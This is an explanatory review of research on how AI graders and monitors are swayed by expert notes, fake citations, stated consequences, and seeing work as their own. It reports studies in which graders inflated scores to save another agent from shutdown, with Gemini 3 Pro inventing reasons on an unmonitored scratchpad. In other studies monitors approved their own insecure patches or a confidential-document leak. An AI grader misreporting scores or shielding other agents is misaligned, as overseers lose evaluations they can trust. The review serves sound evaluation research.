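### How many correct verdicts changed

Brown and colleagues first had each grader judge every item three times and took the majority verdict as the grader's own. They then added a note to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the rest. In the note, they told the grader that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The grader judged the item three more times, and they again took the majority verdict. They used automatic checks to determine the correct answers. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the note was added.

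Three of the five datasets come from AJ-Bench, a benchmark for graders with tools, and cover databases, files and web research. The others are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix reported software bugs. These are the harmful flip rates:

| Grader | Databases | Files | Web research | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
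| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3 235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 17% |

The averages give each dataset equal weight, although SWE-Bench supplied more than half of the items. Counting every item equally lowers Opus's rate to 38%, Qwen's to 24% and Sonnet's to 11%, and raises GPT-OSS's to 28%. Qwen's 77% is based on only 47 verdicts.

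A grader that was accurate without the notes could still be swayed by them. Opus was the most accurate of the four without notes, at 76.3%, but its accuracy would fall to 47.0% if the notes appeared only in the cases it had judged correctly. Sonnet's would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%. Sonnet may have had an advantage on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, because the agent it was grading there was also Sonnet 4.6.

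Even a weak remark seemed to have some effect. When the note came from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might not have finished, the harmful flip rate averaged 11% across the 20 combinations of grader and dataset, and was 8% across all items.

Brown and colleagues attribute these changes to the notes because they used majority verdicts, but a majority of three reduces noise without removing it. If a grader passes a piece of good work 70% of the time, then after one majority of passes, the next three runs will produce a majority of fails 22% of the time. The paper reports no second set of three runs without a note, which would have measured this noise. Noise can't plausibly explain a rate of 40%, but it could explain a good part of the 8% to 11% for the feeble remark.

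### When deferring would pay

The notes always contradicted the grader, so they were right only when the grader was wrong. For Opus, that was 24% of the time, which would be a very poor record for a domain expert. The notes led Opus to correct 150 wrong verdicts, but also to change 287 correct verdicts to wrong ones.

These counts give a rough idea of what more reliable notes would do. Suppose an expert is right with probability *a*, makes mistakes independently of the grader, and has no effect when the two agree. Opus's expected gain in correct verdicts would be

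150*a* − 287(1 − *a*),

which is positive when *a* is above 287/437, or about 66%. The same calculation gives a break-even point of 62% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 49% for Sonnet. With an expert who is right nine times in ten, Opus's accuracy would rise from 76% to about 87%.

Deferring to a reliable expert can be reasonable, as in the payroll example, but it is a fault after a decisive check, such as counting the 200 rows.

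A note can also lead to better checking. In one web research task, an agent claimed that a film director's published list of favourites included a certain film, but the page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the grader assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film wasn't on the list and correctly failed the work. About a third of the helpful changes involved a new check like this one. In another 38%, the grader reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29% it adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

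### What in the note made the difference

To compare different notes, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a more sensitive task. Sonnet read records of failed attempts and marked which errors were present from a list of seven or nine types. The notes named every error on the list. A note's effect is the share of the errors Sonnet didn't mark on its own that it marked when given the note. If Sonnet marked two of seven errors on its own and four with the note, the effect would be two out of five, or 40%.

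| What varied | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Tells the grader to treat the work as having them | 46% |
| | Asks the grader to check for them | 22–24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | None given | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier AI grader | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
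| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Placement | System prompt | 77% |
| | User's message after the record | 66% |
| | Within or at the end of the agent's own messages | 34–43% |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as placebo text of equal length. This is good evidence that the claim matters, rather than the extra text or the mere mention of an expert. Scattering the claim through the agent's messages 25 times had about the same effect as adding it once at the end.

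Most of this pattern is sensible. People also give more weight to experts than to automated checkers, and to "definitely" than to "possibly". An unattributed claim had more effect than one from an automated checker or an earlier AI grader, so naming a weak source is better than naming none. But the effects are worryingly large. A failed attempt is unlikely to contain every error on a general list, yet the expert's note led Sonnet to mark four-fifths of the errors it had left unmarked.

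This task has no correct answers, so some of the added marks may be right, especially when the note was only a request to check. The notes also differ slightly in wording unrelated to the source. The one credited to an AI grader used "identified" where the others used "pre-tagged". All of these results come from one grader, so the exact percentages may not apply to others.

The first comparison is the most useful for a developer who needs to pass on a reviewer's doubts. Asking the grader to "check whether overtime is right for night shifts" directs it to the same issue as the claim "the reviewer found that overtime is wrong for night shifts", but with much less pressure to agree.

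### Why notes about failure had more effect

A false note could make a grader reject good work or accept bad work. Brown and colleagues measured these two errors separately. They pooled the four graders and counted only verdicts that had been correct.

| Dataset | Correct passes changed to fails | Correct fails changed to passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
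| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, the notes pushed graders towards failing the work more easily than towards passing it. This could reflect a general readiness to condemn work, but the notes also differed in what they claimed. One note claimed that the agent had left some requirements unmet, and the other that it had met all of them. A grader can justify the first claim with one debatable detail, while one failed check refutes the second. A fairer comparison would use claims that are equally hard to refute, such as that one named requirement was or wasn't met.

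SWE-Bench may be different because its records often include tests that the agent ran and passed. These tests make it harder to convince a grader that good work failed. They also make a false claim of success more believable, since the agent can pass its own tests and still fail the hidden tests that determine whether its work is correct.

### Three ways of reaching the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues also examined how the graders went wrong. A panel of three language models compared each changed run with the same grader's run without a note and classified the change as one of three types.

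In over-trust, the grader gathers much the same evidence as it does without the note, reaches the correct conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the note. The database example at the start of this section is a clear case. Often the grader reinterprets a detail instead of openly deferring. In another task, an agent identifying musical instruments in a museum's collection called one a huqin. Both with and without the note, the grader found that the museum calls this instrument an erhu, which is a member of the huqin family. It rejected the answer when it had the note, but accepted it in two of the three runs without one. The one rejection without a note makes this example less convincing than the database one.

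The grader hallucinates when it invents a fact or requirement to support the note. One grader confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files correctly, then concluded that the agent had worked in a backup folder and left the real one untouched. The backup folder was the one the grader was supposed to assess.

Under-investigation means that the grader stops looking too early. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead made up a table with 12 rows. Without a note in its prompt, the grader counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the problem and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, it looked only at the invented table and rated the work 95% complete.

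Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful changes by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The two open models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, had more of the other two types. These shares include both pass/fail verdicts and ratings of qualities such as completeness, but only the verdicts are backed by automatic checks.

Human annotations support the main result. Three people independently classified 97 harmful changes to pass/fail verdicts from the four graders, and by majority they labelled 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel of models agreed with them in 74% of cases. The panel labelled 26 cases hallucination, compared with nine for the human majority, so it probably underestimates over-trust. One panel member, DeepSeek R1, matched the human labels only about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three options.

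These types call for different remedies. Requiring more checks might help a grader that investigates too little, but it does nothing for one that already has the right evidence and overrules it. A later section covers the four remedies that Brown and colleagues tried.

### Longer investigations and changed verdicts

The two open models tended to resist a false note better when they investigated more, while the Claude graders tended to resist it less well. The correlation between the number of turns a grader took and whether its verdict changed for the worse was −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. For the Claude graders, it was +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling these graders to look harder would not fix the problem.

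The correlations don't show whether investigating longer affects how often a note changes the verdict, because the graders chose how long to investigate. Ambiguous work probably takes longer to check and leaves more room for a note to change the verdict. The correlations also pool all five datasets, which differ in how many turns they need and how often verdicts change.

The causation could even run the other way, since a grader whose evidence contradicts the expert has a reason to keep looking. In the database example, the grader declared the evidence clear, but the conflict with the expert's note apparently led it to make several more queries to reconcile the two.

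The correlations are also weak, since a correlation of 0.23 means the number of turns accounts for only about 5% of the variation. To find out whether investigation itself does harm, a researcher would have to randomly assign graders to short and long investigations of the same items.

### Citations inside the graded work

The work itself can also contain an appeal to authority, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. This differs from a reviewer's note because the writer of the work controls the citation and has a reason to impress the grader. The grader also has to assess the citation as part of the work, since a relevant, genuine source can improve an answer and an invented one should count against it.

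Early studies found that false references could sway graders. Discussions of this effect usually start with an experiment by Guiming Chen and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues cited it as evidence that invented citations make graders less accurate, and included such citations in CALM, their set of tests for 12 biases. They had a language model add a made-up book, web address or quotation to the worse of two answers, then counted how often the grader's choice stayed the same. Another test added a claim that most people preferred one of the answers.

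| Grader | Same prompt run twice | Fake citation added | Claimed majority added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 71.0% |

Each figure is the share of choices that stayed the same. Fake citations changed about 24% of ChatGPT's choices but only 1% of GPT-4 Turbo's, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the same prompt was run again. The subtraction is approximate because the repeat runs covered a larger set of items. Claude 3.5 was fairly resistant to fake citations, but the share of choices it changed was 30 percentage points higher when it was told what most people preferred. Resistance to one kind of authority is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another. Fake web addresses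 had less effect than fake books and quotations.

These figures don't show which way the choices moved. Ye and colleagues describe a grader that openly favoured an answer for its fake citation, but a grader that distrusted the citation and switched to the better answer would also count as having changed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) also points out that the better answer always came first, so position bias could make a grader look more accurate than it was.

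Lukassen and colleagues corrected both problems when they reran nine of the CALM tests in October 2026. They shuffled the order and put fake citations on the better answer as well as the worse one. Comparing the two versions shows whether a grader favors or penalizes citations, because a grader that favors them makes mistakes when they are on the worse answer. The study compared language models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Across all the tests, the typed decision models were more biased than the language models of 2026.

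The best evidence that references can lower an answer's score comes from *Style Outweighs Substance* by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who were trying to raise a small model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a baseline model. Adding real references on the general subject to the end of each answer reduced the score by 49%. Spreading five to seven references through each answer, chosen to fit GPT-4's answer to the same question, reduced it by 48%. The grader, GPT-4o mini, often called the citations "unnecessary".

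The trick failed, and Feuer and colleagues present this as a sign that graders are robust to such tricks. But a grader that halves a score because of some added references isn't very robust. When the researchers changed an important fact in each of another model's answers, that model's score fell by only 13%. Irrelevant references make an answer longer and less focused, so some penalty is reasonable, but it's hard to see why it should be larger than the penalty for a serious factual error.

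The two results are compatible. A single citation that looks relevant may make an answer seem better researched, while a string of unnecessary ones looks like padding. The results also come from different graders, and Ye and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o mini.

### Levels of expertise and prestige

Several studies from 2026 examine whether a higher-ranking source has more influence, but only some of them test graders. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, compared pairs of answers. A label after each answer attributed it to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. The labels were invented, and each pair appeared again with the labels swapped. The graders most favoured answers attributed to experts, followed by those attributed to humans, language models and unknown sources, in that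 order.

Unlike the Claude graders that deferred openly to an expert, these graders almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices. In the comparisons of humans, language models and unknown sources, no grader referred to the label in more than about 2% of its explanations. A developer who searches a grader's explanations for signs of deference would therefore find the open cases but miss most of the influence of a short label.

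Mentioning a label doesn't stop a grader from being influenced by it either. When the labels gave a date instead of a source, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations of factual comparisons, and Qwen3 235B did so in 57%. Swapping the dates still changed how often they chose the first answer, by 37 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested finer differences in rank. The 11 models answered multiple-choice questions, rather than grading, after a hint such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B". Each subject had four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

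A small version of DeepSeek R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without a hint. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 2 points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. A correct hint from the physician raised its accuracy by 38 points, but a correct hint from the student lowered it by 13. The model seems to have discounted the student's opinion so heavily that it was less likely to choose the right answer when the student suggested it.

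Mammen and colleagues' method can't support their other conclusion, that reasoning doesn't protect a model from being swayed by authority. They measured preferences among the options directly, without letting the models write anything first, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason. One of these, Qwen3 4B Thinking, scored about 26% on those medical questions without a hint, which is close to chance.

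Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, studied the prestige of publications rather than people. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Fabricated citations raised all seven models' error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims the effect was mixed, and some models made fewer errors when a citation was present. Journal prestige made no consistent difference.

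Some of the errors on true claims may be reasonable objections to the citations. If a prompt attributes a true claim to a source that doesn't exist, the attribution is still false, and prompts beginning with "According to" were among the worst for most models. Many of the real citations were also unrelated to the claim. Khurana and colleagues took half of the citations from a different field and had no matching sources for general knowledge, the subject with the highest error rates.

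A person's rank may matter more than a journal's prestige because "board-certified physician" states the rank outright, while a journal's name indicates prestige only if the model recognises it. These two studies tested models that were answering questions or responding to claims. A grader that checks facts does something similar, but it also has instructions about what to assess. The note experiments by Brown and colleagues are better evidence that a source's apparent standing affects a grader's verdict.

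## What the evaluator is told about consequences and whose work it seems to be

A prompt may also mention what will happen to a model that scores well or badly. That isn't evidence of the work's quality, so it shouldn't change a verdict when the rubric is clear. If the rubric is vague, a grader can reasonably let the consequences of a mistake decide a borderline case. For example, a grader has good reason to be stricter about safety if a model that passes will be released to millions of people.

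In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested three notes to the grader about consequences. One said that models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining, and another that they would be permanently shut down. The third said that models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users. Without a note, the system prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant."

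Three graders judged the same 1,520 responses as SAFE or UNSAFE under all four grading prompts. The responses answered 150 requests from HarmBench, 150 from WildGuard (a collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots) and 80 ordinary questions from MT-Bench. Each of these 380 requests had a good answer, a refusal, an overtly harmful answer and a borderline one. One borderline answer accurately described which household chemicals react dangerously but left out the safety advice.

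These are the shares of borderline answers graded UNSAFE:

| Grader | Benchmark | No note | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
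| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Gupta and colleagues highlight R1's drop from 33.1% to 23.3%, which is about 15 of the 150 answers. The drop occurred under the deployment note, although the paper's discussion attributes it to the threat of shutdown. They call the result a paradox because they had expected the deployment note to make graders stricter. They argue that training has made the models habitually avoid conflict, so any mention of high stakes makes them lenient.

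More simply, leniency helps the graded model under all three notes, since it avoids retraining or shutdown in two cases and earns wider use in the third. The result is therefore paradoxical only if the grader is responding to the consequences for users. But favouring the graded model doesn't explain why the graders became stricter on refusals to MT-Bench questions in all nine combinations of grader and note.

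### How good the evidence for leniency is

Gupta and colleagues' main statistical argument is that, excluding MT-Bench, 58 of the 72 combinations of grader, benchmark, type of response and note moved towards leniency. This would almost never happen if each were equally likely to go either way. But that count includes combinations in which nothing changed. In the paper's full results, the UNSAFE rate fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in ten and rose in 16, so even counting ties gives 56, not 58.

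The 72 combinations also aren't independent. All three notes are compared with the same run without a note, so if that run happens to be strict, all three will look lenient. If the notes had no effect and the four runs differed only by chance, the run without a note would be the strictest a quarter of the time, so all three notes would look lenient twice as often as they would with separate baselines. The same responses also appear under every grader, and two of the graders come from the same company. The test treats the 72 combinations as separate pieces of evidence, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

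The shift towards leniency was clearer on HarmBench than on WildGuard. On HarmBench, the UNSAFE rate fell in 30 combinations and rose in three. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13, which is close to what chance would produce. The average shift towards leniency was 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. The deployment note, which produced the surprising result, made graders very slightly stricter on WildGuard.

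Gupta and colleagues report larger averages, from 2.2 to 3.5 points depending on the grader and note, and say these cover both benchmarks. Averaging their full results gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. Several of the published figures match the HarmBench results alone, so the WildGuard results were probably left out by mistake.

Noise is also a problem because the study has no baseline from repeated runs, and R1, the grader with the highlighted shift, ran at temperature 0.6 (the other two ran at zero). Gupta and colleagues tested five of the largest shifts with McNemar's test, which compares how many verdicts changed in each direction, and report that all five were statistically significant. They picked these from about 100 comparisons, so one or two might look significant by luck, but probably not all five. The borderline HarmBench answers are the best evidence for a real effect, since all three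 graders became more lenient on them under all three notes.

Even there, the consequences may not be the cause. Each two-sentence note began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and its first sentence described the purpose of the evaluation. The study had no comparison note of similar length that left out consequences, like the placebo text Brown and colleagues used. Gupta and colleagues predicted that shutdown would have a much stronger effect than retraining because it is irreversible, but on HarmBench it had the weakest average effect of the three (2.0 points, against 3.2 for retraining and 2.8 for deployment). The results would look much like this if any official-sounding note made these graders a little more lenient.

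The grading prompt also never defines "unsafe". Without a note, Qwen graded 77% of the refusals to ordinary MT-Bench questions UNSAFE and DeepSeek V3 graded 55%, so both seem to have applied the word to unhelpful answers as well as dangerous ones. A grader's verdicts are probably easier to change when the prompt doesn't define the standard, as the results for copyright requests in Zhang's study suggested.

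It is also unclear how many of the changes were errors. Gupta and colleagues call R1's shift a 30% drop in detecting unsafe content, but they chose the borderline answers to be ambiguous, and nobody established which were unsafe. Leniency made the verdicts on good answers more accurate. Qwen wrongly flagged 10% of the good HarmBench answers without a note and 7.3% with each of the three notes. The clearest loss of accuracy was on the overtly harmful HarmBench answers, where Qwen's detection rate fell from 96% to 92% under the shutdown and deployment notes.

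A developer has little reason to tell a grader what its scores will lead to, so the advice to leave this out doesn't depend on the answers to these questions. The size of the effect matters more for graders that can work out the consequences themselves, and the study's three open models are too old to show how current models would behave.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the consequences

R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that the grader was considering the consequences, and report finding none. They conclude that reading a grader's chain of thought can't reveal this bias.

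The search keywords included specific terms, such as "decommission" and "millions of users", but also ordinary words like "production", "consequence" and "permanently". R1 is unlikely to have judged hundreds of answers about dangerous and illegal activities without once writing "consequence". An exact zero more likely means that the search failed, perhaps because the program had no reasoning text to search. Running it on a few passages that plainly mention the consequences would have settled this. The results table also covers only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments, including 64 of the 960 that R1 should have made on MT-Bench.

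Even a working keyword search would miss a grader that expressed the thought in other words. The claim that graders can be influenced silently is still plausible, because Marioriyad and colleagues found that graders rarely mentioned the source labels that swayed them.

In other experiments, graders did write about the consequences. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, put eight models in situations where doing their task properly would get another AI agent shut down, and all eight sometimes acted to protect it. In some situations, the task was to grade the other agent's work, and an honest grade would be low enough to get it shut down. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes what two of Google's models wrote on a scratchpad they had been told nobody would monitor. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against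 protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to mark wrong answers as right, and wrote that this would raise the other agent's score above the shutdown threshold.

These situations differ from a note in a system prompt in ways that could explain the contrast. The grader had a record of working with the other agent, one particular agent's survival depended on the grade, and the grader knew the threshold. These details give a model more to reason about than a general remark about models with low scores.

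*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that graders favor the other agent in their evaluations, and more so when the two have a record of working well together. The size of the effect replicated less reliably than its direction, and Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, graders protected the human about as much as the AI, which makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation. This also suggests that a grader of human work could be lenient if the prompt reveals that someone's job depends on the score.

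### Rating an action as one's own

The evaluator is often the same model that produced the work. For instance, a coding agent may review its own change before submitting it, or judge whether a command it has proposed is safe. Developers can set up this self-review in several ways, and Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that the setup affects the rating.

A conversation with a language model consists of messages, or turns, each marked as coming from the user or from the model. Khullar and colleagues compared three places for the same piece of work:

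| Arrangement | Where the work appears | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, in a new conversation | Rate this proposed patch |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier message | Now rate the patch above |
| Same turn | In the message that also contains the rating | Write a patch, then rate it |

Self-attribution bias means rating an action more favourably when the conversation makes it look like the evaluator's own. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025, and all ten showed the bias in at least some settings.

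In one setting, each model rated the correctness of its patches for SWE-Bench bugs. The measure was how well the ratings separated patches that passed the hidden tests from those that failed.

The measure for this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Imagine accepting every patch rated above some cutoff. As the cutoff drops, more of the passing patches get through, but so do more of the failing ones. The curve plots the first share against the second, and the area under it equals

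AUROC = P(passing patch rated higher) + ½ P(equal ratings),

where the two patches are a randomly chosen passing one and a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 1 means that every passing patch has a higher rating than every failing one, and random ratings score 0.5.

Suppose three passing patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two failing ones get 7 and 3. The passing patch has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the grader became more generous only to the failing patches, rating them 8 and 7, the AUROC would drop to 3.5/6, or 0.58. Like a correlation, the AUROC is unaffected by a uniform shift. If the grader added one point to all five original ratings, it would stay at 0.83, although more bad patches would then pass a fixed cutoff.

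When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same turn. It ranked a failing patch above a passing one in about 1% of pairs in a fresh context, and in 8% to 11% when the patches were visibly its own. The bias raised the ratings of failing patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch, more than those of passing ones.

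The fresh-context figure is surprisingly high for a grader that only reads the code. In a comment on *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that almost every grader seemed to give GPT-5's patches lower average ratings than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano. This raises some doubt about how well the ratings reflect quality in general, but it doesn't affect the comparison between arrangements, which uses the same patches throughout.

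### Approving insecure code and leaked documents

Another setting involved prompt injection, in which text that an AI reads while working contains instructions its user never gave. Khullar and colleagues added comments to program files, supposedly from the maintainers, that encouraged insecure code. They kept only the cases in which the model followed a comment and wrote a vulnerable patch, so approving any of these patches would be a mistake. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. The ratio alone doesn't show how serious this is, since approvals could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

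In a simulation where an AI handles a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in this direction were uncommon, but they happened five to ten times as often as reversals in the opposite direction.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code and found no consistent effect on the bias.

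Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues described the same insecure patches as the grader's own, as another model's, or without attributing them to anyone. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had just written. A developer therefore can't assume that adding "another model wrote this" to a follow-up question will remove the bias, although the study tested such statements only in fresh contexts.

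In Marioriyad and colleagues' study, by contrast, labels naming an expert or a human as the source did change the graders' choices. Those labels were a hint about how good an answer was likely to be, which "You wrote this" is not, unless the grader rates its own work highly.

### Why tests on stored examples can miss the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, because they can label the examples once and reuse them for every new prompt. To test the previous-turn arrangement this way, a developer inserts each stored action into the conversation as if the model had produced it. Khullar and colleagues call this off-policy evaluation. In on-policy evaluation, the model judges actions that it generated itself.

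The bias was much stronger on-policy, when a model rated patches it had actually written. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both arrangements that presented them as its own, while GPT-5 scored only 0.92 and 0.89 on its own patches. The two cases also differ in grader, so Sonnet might simply be less biased than GPT-5. But Khullar and colleagues also had each model rate every other model's patches, and ratings were inflated mainly when the grader had written the patch.

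A test on stored patches could easily mislead a developer. Suppose a coding agent merges any change that it rates 7 or higher. In the test, nearly all the faulty patches from other models score below 7, so the cutoff looks safe. In use, the agent rates its own faulty patches a point or two higher, and many of them get merged. The test would not have revealed this, even with a large collection of patches and perfect labels.

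Testing on fresh output avoids the problem but takes more work, because the developer has to run the model on new tasks and find out which of its actions were really faulty or harmful. Hidden tests can do this automatically for code, but someone has to judge each case involving leaked documents or risky commands. A well-behaved model may also rarely produce the bad actions that the monitor should catch. Khullar and colleagues used injected instructions and staged pressure partly to get around this shortage.

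The bias can appear even with stored examples. The study included 200 stored computer-use situations, half of them phishing or scam emails, and the ratings still shifted. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a forerunner from 2025, reports a similar result. Models that were forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

On stored essays about ethical dilemmas, the effect often reversed. Khullar and colleagues write that shifts in the model's own favour were more common, but in their table of average shifts, seven of the ten models rated an essay as more harmful when it appeared to be their own. Gemma 3 27B was 2.4 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.7 points more lenient. A developer who tests a model on these essays could therefore expect it to monitor its own work strictly when it would in fact be lenient.

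The previous-turn arrangement is attractive because it is simple and saves computation. The service can reuse much of its earlier processing of the conversation when it answers a follow-up question. Moving the action into a fresh context, a remedy that a later section covers, means processing it again. Confessions, a method in which developers train a model to report honestly on what it has just done, use the same arrangement. One commenter who works on confessions asked whether models go easier on themselves than on others in that format, and concluded from the researchers' charts that they do.

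### How this differs from preferring one's own style

Researchers already knew that graders can favour their own writing, a tendency called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models judge news summaries written by themselves, other models and people. All three distinguished their own summaries most easily from the human ones, and also preferred their own most strongly over the human ones. Self-preference concerns a choice between different texts, and it isn't always a mistake, because a stronger model's summaries may be better.

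Self-attribution bias concerns one text in two arrangements, so differences in quality can't explain it. The following average ratings are invented to show how the two effects can be measured separately:

| | Grader's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Previous turn | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Self-preference is the difference across the first row, which is 0.1 points here. This figure would need adjusting if one model's patches were better. Self-attribution bias is the difference down a column, which is 1.5 points for the grader's own patches and 0.2 points for the other model's.

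The graders showed little leniency towards their own code in fresh contexts, so a liking for their own style can't account for the bias. The follow-up question also can't be making graders more generous in general, because it didn't raise their ratings of other models' patches by as much. The bias seems to require both the position in the conversation and text the model actually wrote.

The reason the combination matters is unknown. Khullar and colleagues suggest that having produced an action works like a commitment and biases later judgments, as it does in people who keep investing in a failing project because they started it. A model might also recognise its own text and trust it more when the conversation shows that the model wrote it. Or whatever led the model to write a faulty patch, such as a misreading of the bug, might stay in the conversation and make the patch look right again.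 If so, removing the model's earlier working but leaving the patch in the model's own turn should reduce the bias.

None of these explanations requires the model to protect itself deliberately. Some safety researchers worry that an AI with hidden aims would approve harmful actions by other copies of itself. A monitor with self-attribution bias would also approve some of these actions, so Khullar and colleagues warn against treating such leniency as decisive evidence of a hidden plan. Their experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias has yet to be measured in agents that have worked for hours and have thousands of their own messages in the conversation.

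## Work that arrives with its own explanation

Work often comes with an argument for accepting it. In the payroll example, the author's comment describes the fix and adds that "the total is now correct". A grader can use this comment to find the relevant code and check it, or it can trust the comment and pass the change without checking the code.

Explanations carry real information, so a grader shouldn't simply ignore them. To separate useful influence from undue influence, a developer can have the same work graded with the explanation shown and with it hidden, then calculate two differences:

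*W* = share of wrong work accepted when shown − share of wrong work accepted when hidden

*R* = share of correct work accepted when shown − share of correct work accepted when hidden

A helpful explanation makes *W* negative, *R* positive, or both. If both are positive, the explanation has made the grader more lenient, and if both are negative, it has made the grader stricter. When a fraction *r* of the work is correct, accuracy changes by

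*rR* − (1 − *r*)*W*.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a grader. If most of the work is wrong, a grader that becomes stricter about everything will look more accurate, even if it has become worse at telling good work from bad.

### Showing and hiding the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten graders judge language models' answers with or without the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The graders had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without first reasoning themselves.

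The paper gives each kind of error as a share of all answers. Converting these figures to shares of the wrong and right answers gives the following acceptance rates for 500 short factual questions:

| Writer | Grader | Wrong, hidden | Wrong, shown | Right, hidden | Right, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
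| Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 8B | 23% | 91% | 74% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 78% | 98% |
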